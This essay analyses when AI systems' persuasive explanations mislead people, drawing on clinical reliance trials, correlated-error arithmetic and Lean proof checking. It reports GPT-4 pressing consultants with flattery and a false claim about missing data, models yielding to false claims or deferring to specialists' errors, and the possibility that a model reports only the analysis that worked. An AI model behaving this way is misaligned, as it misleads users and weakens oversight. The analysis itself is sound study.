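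People therefore have a strong reason to follow an accurate model when the alternative is to overrule it on their own judgement. The reason is weaker when they can verify the answer, because a false alarm then wastes only the time it takes to look something up. But checking helps only if the check can reveal the error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent whose work sometimes contained defects that caused no visible failure. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident, partly because they ran generic checks that did not expose them.

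*Counting the Bandages* (2026) measures how much additional checks help an AI reviewer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed AI-written summaries of nine financial figures and could look figures up in the companies' official filings. It caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. When the researchers told it the true error rate, it made more lookups if errors were more common. AI reviewers may therefore also check less as the work they review improves.

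## When a single mistake is costly

As models become more accurate, people give them harder and more important work, so each error may do more harm even as errors become rarer. The view that rewarding convincing explanations is harmless assumes that the remaining errors do little harm or that somebody catches them in time.

Suppose a company uses a model to draft customer emails. The model is wrong 1% of the time, and each accepted error costs $100. The company later gets a model that is wrong only 0.1% of the time and has it draft contracts, where an accepted error costs $2,000. If staff accept everything, the expected loss per document is

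emails: 1% × $100 = $1

contracts: 0.1% × $2,000 = $2

The loss doubles, even though the newer model makes a tenth as many mistakes. It grows even more if staff check less because they trust the newer model. If they caught half the errors in emails but catch none in contracts, the loss quadruples, from $0.50 to $2.

A larger expected loss doesn't by itself make persuasion harmful, because a right answer about a contract is also worth more than a right answer in an email. If gains and losses both grow twentyfold, the stakes ratio stays the same while the odds that an answer is right improve from 99:1 to 999:1. This makes it easier to justify persuading staff to accept more answers, as long as persuasion affects right and wrong answers in the same proportion as before. If only the loss grows, the stakes ratio rises twentyfold but the odds improve only about tenfold, so the safety margin roughly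 halves. Losses are most likely to outgrow gains when nobody can undo the mistake. For example, a good contract draft may save a lawyer an afternoon, but a missing clause could make the company lose a lawsuit.

Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, works out how accurate an AI must be to meet a given limit on errors. The main equation is

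error rate = reliance × (1 − AI's accuracy)

For an inexperienced nurse with a complex task, the AI must be right at least 78% of the time to keep errors below 20%, and 89% of the time to keep them below 10%. The same equation gives about 99% for a limit of 1%. The nurse already follows the AI's advice more than 90% of the time, so almost all further improvement has to come from making the AI more accurate. These figures are only illustrative. The data on reliance come from 3,502 lay people who predicted the results of speed dates. The equation assumes that the nurse is as likely to follow wrong advice as right advice, and that a nurse who overrides the AI is always right, although Tajima also tries a version without the second assumption.

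### One model, many users

Suppose one doctor at each of 1,000 hospitals faces the same question about a drug. If each has a 1% chance of getting it wrong, independently of the others, about ten will make a mistake, and more than 25 almost never will. If they all follow one model that is consistently wrong on 1% of such questions, usually nobody makes a mistake, but on one question in 100 all 1,000 do. The average number of mistakes per question is ten in both cases.

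The difference matters if harm grows faster than the number of mistakes. A health service can probably treat ten poisoned patients, but 1,000 at once might overwhelm it. One fund that sells shares because of a faulty analysis loses its own money, while hundreds that sell for the same reason could cause a crash.

In practice, not everyone would receive the same error, because people word their questions differently and a model's answers vary. But the errors that remain as models improve tend to be those that a model repeats in every draft, and these could reach a great many people. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of American physicians use language models, and cites an industry estimate that in 2025 more than 100 million Americans received care from a physician who had used an AI tool designed for clinicians.

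When a model gives thousands of users the same error, somebody is more likely to notice it, and a developer who learns of it may be able to correct it for everyone. Convincing explanations weaken this protection, because an explanation without warning signs looks sound to most people who read it.

### A second reader of the same explanation

Organisations often ask a second person to review important decisions. If each of two readers misses 40% of wrong answers, and they miss different ones at random, only 16% get past both. But some errors are harder to see than others. Let m be the chance that a reader misses a particular error. If both readers work from the same text and are equally skilled, the share that gets past both is

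average of m² = (average of m)² + variance of m

Suppose 60% of errors are obvious and the other 40% have no visible sign. Two readers will both miss that 40%, so the second catches nothing the first missed. Training that hides some errors and leaves others obvious therefore makes a second reader less useful. Using experienced readers only partly solves this. In the mammogram study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when they saw a wrong suggestion.

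Omissions are especially hard to notice. Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on cases based on real requests from physicians to specialists. Specialists had rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. Depending on the system, the advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A good argument for three tests doesn't show that a fourth is missing, so to notice the gap, the second reader would have to work out what the patient needs without relying on the model's list.

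A different AI model can be a better reviewer than the one that gave the advice. Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from different companies did better than teams in which one company's models reviewed their own work, which suggests that the errors of different companies' models only partly overlap. The gains depended on using a strong model as the final reviewer.

AI reviewers may also defer to people. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), researchers gave models a medical question with a physician's wrong answer. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5 shifted most towards the wrong answer when the prompt attributed it to a specialist in the field. If a specialist accepts one model's mistake and asks another model to confirm it, the specialist's endorsement may therefore make the second model more likely to agree.

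### Clinicians who accept wrong advice

The most direct evidence on harmful mistakes comes from a randomised trial in Pakistan, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In mid-2025, 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases, with advice from ChatGPT-4o that they could consult or ignore. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half saw the model's advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

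| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's advice was sound. If those physicians did as well on the three unaltered cases as the first group did overall, they chose the correct diagnosis only about 62% of the time when the advice was flawed. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians did worse with wrong advice than they would have with none.

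Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, examined what made wrong advice convincing. They built a dermatology assistant that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports to support its answers. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions, saw the assistant's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could then change their own answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

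The physicians' view of the sources went along with large differences in what they accepted:

| | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: adopted the right answer | 76.9% | 34.0% |
| Physician right, AI wrong: gave up the right answer | 65.2% | 8.0% |

Relying on the sources was reasonable, because the assistant was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question saw support for its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But physicians were also much more likely to follow its wrong advice when they saw such support. The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not vary the support at random, so some physicians may have judged the sources supportive because the answer had already persuaded them.

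How an AI explains its advice can matter as much as whether it explains it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Advice with step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI. A diagnosis with little or no explanation raised it by 5.0 points, which could be due to chance.

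When both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, about 30% of radiologists' answers in each of two groups matched the wrong diagnosis. A third group received a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and 80% of its answers matched the wrong diagnosis at the top. This result is surprising because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. It is also uncertain, because GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, and the cases differed between formats.

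Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find errors. Part of its advantage may come from GPT-4 being right more often in that format, 80% of the time compared with 75%. The advantage remained in an analysis that allowed for this difference, but it was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

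### Clinicians who turn down right advice

Rejecting advice can be risky in medicine, because a patient who needs treatment may go without it. Wu and colleagues calculated that if a physician took none of the possible actions in their cases, this could have caused severe harm in 37% of them, more than following any of the AI systems they tested.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) measured how often physicians fail to benefit from good advice. Ninety-seven participants, most of them kidney specialists, worked on difficult written cases, and 53 chosen at random saw suggestions from GPT-5 after giving their own answers. Participants included the right diagnosis in their top three in 57.5% of cases with AI and 37.2% without it. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%.

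Physicians started out wrong in 178 cases where GPT-5 was right. They corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. Only one of the 69 answers that were right at the start became wrong after a mistaken suggestion. Physicians in this trial got many more diagnoses wrong by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice, so more convincing explanations might have helped considerably.

The figure of one in 69 may overstate how well physicians resist errors. The 69 seem to include every initially correct answer, and GPT-5 probably agreed with most of them. Participants also listed up to three diagnoses, so they could add the AI's suggestion without dropping their own. This may be a good way to use AI when a patient can be tested for several diseases, but it doesn't help a surgeon who must decide whether to operate.

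Wu and colleagues found a similar loss in a randomised study of 101 American physicians, who each wrote treatment plans for six cases. They had to work without AI on a third of the cases, could use GPT-5.4 on another third, and could use any tool on the rest. Their plans were better when AI was available, but they often left out good suggestions that GPT-5.4 had made. If they had added every suggestion, their plans would have been better than both the ones they wrote and the model's. More convincing explanations can't help physicians who don't read them, and some in the study made little or no use of the AI.

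Other trials summarised by Bentegeac and colleagues fit this pattern. A 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues found no clear benefit from giving physicians access to a language model, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than either group. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% or 85% with AI, depending on how they worked with it, while the AI alone scored 90%.

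The trials in Pakistan and in nephrology support opposite worries. The Pakistan trial put errors into half of the advice that one group received, so overreliance had many chances to appear. In the nephrology trial, underreliance had many chances to appear because the model was usually right in cases where physicians were usually wrong. Accurate models make situations like the nephrology trial more common, and persuasion helps most in those situations.

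### Arguing with the model

When a user checks a doubtful answer by asking the model to justify it, the model may respond with a more persuasive case for the same mistake. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied this in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, which Walsh summarises in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*. The researchers followed 72 people at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment. They recorded all 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in GPT-4's replies.

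When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 often defended it by adding statistics and analysis. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes how so much unrequested material could lead people to set aside their own expert judgement. If consultants persisted, the model apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept its original conclusion. Later replies combined more tactics. In one, GPT-4 apologised for the confusion and suggested that the consultant had provided no financial data.

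Downes (2026) objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the business problem may not have a correct answer. If several brands were reasonable investments, GPT-4 was not necessarily defending a mistake when it stood by its first choice. A more basic limit is that the researchers did not compare GPT-4 with a less persuasive model. The conversations show which tactics it used, but not how many more wrong recommendations consultants accepted because of them. Persuasion may also have appeared to escalate partly because longer conversations leave room for more tactics.

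Newer models can persuade people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. Much of the advantage came from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to reply at human speed and length. But the experiments don't show that newer models defend wrong answers when users challenge them.

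Some models have the opposite fault and give in too easily. University of Arizona News describes a study in which seven models gave way to users who argued for false claims. Challenging a model that always gives in is no more informative than challenging one that never does, because the model reacts the same way whether its first answer was right or wrong. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and, when challenged, stands by 90% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. If it stands by an answer, the chance that the answer is right rises only from 90% to 90.5%.

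Randazzo and colleagues recommend checking facts outside the conversation, asking for neutral rather than confident responses, and having separate AI systems criticise the output. Only the first gives users evidence that does not come from a model's argument.

### A proof checked by computer

A computer could check the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof did not need a convincing explanation. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the communities that maintain Lean and its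 mathematical library certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, describes further computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which confirmed both the original proof and a shorter, 76,000-line version.

Mathematicians traditionally accept a proof after experts have read it and found it convincing. Experts can overlook a gap in a well-written argument, and no one could carefully read 17 million lines. A proof checker accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the definitions, axioms and earlier steps, so elegant or confident wording makes no difference.

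People still have to check that the theorem in Lean really is the Riemann hypothesis, that the proof relies on no extra assumptions, and that the checking software works. The first check takes far less work than reading the proof, and independent checking programs help with the other two. If Claude had first produced 1,000 persuasive but faulty proofs, the checker would have rejected them, and little would have been lost except computing time. A persuasive explanation could still help people understand the proof, and it would do little harm because nobody would need it to decide whether the proof was correct.

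### Costly decisions without such a check

Few important decisions have a check this complete. Many have a partial one.

| Decision | Check that does not rely on the explanation | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a formal proof | A computer checks every step | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |
| Release software | Tests, and formal proofs for some parts | Faults outside what the tests or proofs cover |
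| Approve company accounts | Comparison with bank records | Debts that nobody recorded |
| Prescribe a dose | A drug reference | A wrong diagnosis |
| Choose an investment | Results, often years later | How the alternatives would have done |
| Declare an AI system safe | Tests for known dangers | Dangers that nobody thought to test |

AI-written research falls between these cases. Other researchers can rerun the code, recompute the statistics and look up the references. It is harder to check whether the experiment answers the question, or whether the model tried 20 analyses and reported only the one that worked. A complete log would include the discarded analyses, but someone would have to look for them.

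Safety assessments are even harder to check. Suppose a developer asks a model to judge whether a new AI system is safe to release, and the model writes a report that describes 50 tests and argues that the remaining risk is small. Staff can repeat the tests, but the conclusion also depends on whether these were the right tests and whether the system would behave the same way outside them. Staff may have little evidence on either point except the report's argument. As in the medical cases, the most serious error may be an omission, and if the same model reviews the report, it may overlook the same danger.

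A good track record offers little reassurance when mistakes must be very rare. If n independent assessments were all right, we can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 assessments without an error. A developer with 12 successful assessments could rule out only error rates above about 22%. Even that assumes that somebody found out whether each assessment was right, and that the new system resembles the earlier ones.

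Developers can still get some evidence that does not depend on how convincing the report is. They can plant known flaws in a test system and see whether the model finds them, although this measures only how well it finds flaws of that kind. They can also have another company's model, or a team of people, list the possible dangers before seeing the report. Comparing that list with the report could reveal an omission that someone reading only the report would not notice.

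Rejecting a correct assessment can also do harm. If managers dismiss a correct warning that the system is dangerous, they make a mistake that a more convincing explanation might have prevented. If they dismiss a correct report that it is safe, they can usually run more tests and release it later. Mistakenly accepting that it is safe may be much harder to undo. The stakes ratio (the harm from accepting a wrong report relative to the harm from rejecting a correct one) is therefore much higher for reports of safety than for warnings of danger, but a reward for convincing text encourages persuasion equally in both.
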